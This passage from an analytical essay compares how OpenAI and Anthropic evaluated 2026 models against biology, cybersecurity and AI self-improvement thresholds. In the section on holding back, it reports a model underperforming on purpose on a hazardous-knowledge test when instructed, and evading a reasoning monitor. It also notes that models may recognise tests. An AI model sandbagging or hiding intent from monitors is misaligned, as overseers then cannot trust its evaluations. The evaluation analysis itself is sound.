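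The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is probably more informative than Astra's distance from the threshold. Sol scored 0.529 on the gene-therapy test, 0.30 on the human protein and 0.43 on cell entry. Astra's score improved on the protein test and barely changed on the other two. So a model that far surpassed its predecessor at cyberattacks was only slightly better at this kind of biology. A forecaster who assumed equal progress toward both thresholds would have been badly wrong about one of them.

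SecureBio's findings complicate this a little. Astra was no better than Sol at answering questions about human pathogens, and it was worse on another set of biology questions. But it did better on tasks it had to do by itself. A version of Astra without biological safeguards reached 83% of the published performance when asked to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could design plausible new proteins within SecureBio's limits on time and computing. OpenAI's four tests score the accuracy of predictions, so they could miss an improvement in the ability to carry out a long project.

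All four tests also concern only design. At a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, OpenAI worked on a list of the main bottlenecks between an expert and a new biological threat. Besides design, these include creative ideas, help in the laboratory, help with operations, and laboratory automation. Failing the tests would be enough to rule out Critical if nobody could create a new threat without better design skills than Astra has, but not if an expert could supply the design and needed the model for something else.

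Turner quotes exploratory tests from the next system card, for GPT-6.2, that begin to fill this gap by covering scientific originality and simulated laboratory automation.

OpenAI's two retired tests show that a score, even a low one, can be poor evidence of what a model can do. In one test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero, but someone who knew that exactly one candidate was correct could score about 20% by guessing at random. OpenAI hadn't told the models that there was only one correct answer, though some early versions of Astra worked it out from a label left in the test software. The other test used a second AI model to grade the model's DNA designs, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to imitate the grader's mistakes.

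#### Whether a model could be holding back

Another weakness of ratings that depend on failed tests is that a model might underperform deliberately. OpenAI checked whether it would notice this. When researchers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had failed on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

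Astra did this because researchers told it to, and OpenAI doesn't report that Astra held back in the real biology tests. But the company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to hold back. This affects the biology rating much more than the cyber rating, because a model can't fake a working attack on a browser, although it can pretend to be unable to produce one.

#### Where the two companies put the line

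OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same biological rating as their predecessor, High but not Critical. Mowshowitz reviewed the results and doubted that either model deserved a Critical rating, but was "not so confident that they don't". He worried that the models might recognise the tests or hold back.

Anthropic's two chemical and biological thresholds divide the risk in much the same way, with the lower one covering known weapons and the higher one covering novel ones. Anthropic judged that its 2026 models had reached only the lower threshold. Both companies therefore place their best models between helping a novice with a known threat and helping specialists with a new one. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but they rely on similar kinds of evidence and could be making the same mistake.

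In August 2026, Anthropic reworded the higher threshold to describe a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. This is more concrete than "novel weapons" because it specifies what the team lacks, and evaluators could compare a model's advice with that of such a specialist. It would still be hard to test, because a comparison group drawn from so few people would be tiny and nobody should put the most relevant questions in a test.

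Changing a threshold's wording also makes verdicts harder to compare over time. If Anthropic finds that one model is below the old threshold and a later model is below the new one, readers can't tell how much closer the later model is without assessing both against the same text.

### Automated AI research

Automated research should be the easiest of the three to measure directly, because developers already use their models for it. OpenAI bases its High threshold on this use. According to the GPT-6.2 launch announcement, quoted in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026), a High model helps each of the company's researchers as much as "an additional, highly capable research engineer" would, compared with what they had in 2024.

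In September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was below this level. It used five tests, which required models to find bugs in real research experiments, write fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within five hours, and compete on 72 machine-learning problems. OpenAI had adopted this set for GPT-5.6 Sol after one older test began to saturate and another turned out to include problems that no model could solve under the test conditions.

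The debugging test is the most realistic. It consists of 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to resolve. OpenAI chose it partly because it expects debugging to improve before other research skills, which would make the test a good early warning. Astra resolved 32 of the 41 bugs (78%), below the indicative threshold for High. With so few bugs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so two or three lucky or unlucky results could affect the judgement.

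The other tests resemble the real work less closely. On the small training task, the score is the share of training time that the model saves, and the best human solution saves 72%. Astra beat Sol, but OpenAI notes that success on such a small system doesn't show that a model could design and run the training of a frontier model. The test of improving an existing model gives full marks for matching the version its developer released, so a better result would score no higher.

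OpenAI announced on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement, 75 days after publishing the lower rating for GPT-6 Astra. It rated GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, below High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that the two models have the same ratings in cybersecurity and biology, so only their self-improvement ratings differ.

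This is possible under the definition because a model could save every researcher some time on routine jobs and still not be worth an extra engineer, who would be expected to take on a difficult problem and finish it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work. OpenAI judged that Astra, but not Sol, had as much impact as an extra engineer.

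The boundary between them is not obvious from general benchmarks. According to figures ptd cites from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Sol scored 57.3 and Astra 62.1, and Sol cost about a quarter as much to run. If the threshold is about impact, cost should count too. Four copies of Sol, for the price of one Astra, might help more on research that divides easily into small pieces, but they would be no use on a problem that only Astra can solve.

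Outsiders have no good way to check OpenAI's High rating. Only OpenAI can see how its researchers work, and even OpenAI can't observe how the same researchers would work in 2026 with the tools of 2024. It has to estimate how much the newer tools help, and people's estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable, as METR stressed in its criticism of Anthropic's staff survey. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported outside tests of biology and cybersecurity but only its own tests of self-improvement. The best reason to believe the rating is that it requires stronger safeguards, so giving it went against the company's interests. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting it "rather than dodging".

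#### Anthropic after saturation

Anthropic ran out of useful tests earlier, and its argument changed with each model. It relied first on the staff survey, then mainly on experience using the model. By the August 2026 Risk Report, it had CoBench, on which an internal model scored about 22 points below the company's target.

CoBench improved on the survey because other people could, in principle, repeat the measurement and argue about the target. Like OpenAI's debugging test, it uses problems that a company's own researchers once had to solve. In both tests, someone had already noticed the problem and knew when it had been fixed, so neither measures the ability to decide which problem to work on, which is much of research.

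Anthropic concluded that its models were still below its threshold, with less confidence than before. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's High rating, because the companies set their thresholds at different levels. OpenAI asks whether a model is worth an additional engineer for each researcher. Anthropic asks whether models could replace its whole research staff at a reasonable cost, or have doubled the pace of progress. The threshold Anthropic removed in February, for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, would have been closer to OpenAI's. Since then, readers can't tell from Anthropic's verdicts whether its models would count as High under OpenAI's policy.

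Anthropic let an outsider, METR, look more closely. METR's October estimate was that the company's pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. That is closer to Anthropic's threshold than the CoBench score suggests, but the estimate and the score measure different things.

### How much warning each method gave

In cybersecurity, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. That was enough time to run the expert tests, strengthen the safeguards and delay some of the work. The warning came early for outside users but at best on time for OpenAI's own systems, because Astra already existed and OpenAI had to pause internal work with it that was not yet secure enough.

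The High rating in February gave about six months' notice that Critical might follow, but no indication of when. In July, OpenAI rated Sol High in cybersecurity in its GPT-5.6 card and called it a meaningful step up. A careful reader could have inferred that Critical was getting closer. But even someone who had predicted all of Astra's benchmark scores would not have known that they would lead to a Critical rating, because OpenAI hadn't said in advance which scores would qualify.

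Biology had the longest warning, but nobody can say how good that warning was. The companies began applying their stronger safeguards in May and July 2025, and by November 2026 no public test had shown that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help. If the capability is still some way off, the safeguards have inconvenienced legitimate researchers for well over a year. If it arrived unnoticed in 2026, the safeguards were in place in time. The great advantage of a precautionary rating is that it works in both cases, but a developer can't learn from it which case applies.

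OpenAI gave outsiders no warning before it raised its self-improvement rating from "below High" to "High". It announced the change on the day it released the model, without first saying publicly that it could no longer rule the capability out. Its own staff must have seen the change coming earlier, since the rating is about the model's effect on their work. Anthropic, by contrast, has twice said publicly that it was becoming less sure its models were below a research threshold, but it has given no date.

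Outside testers had too little time or access to extend these warnings by much. SecureBio and Irregular worked on GPT-6 Astra before its release, but OpenAI had already warned about cybersecurity. The AI Security Institute's pre-release work on how easily overseers could monitor Astra was also rushed, and OpenAI reports that the institute couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. An evaluator who can't see why a model failed has a harder time judging whether it was close to succeeding.
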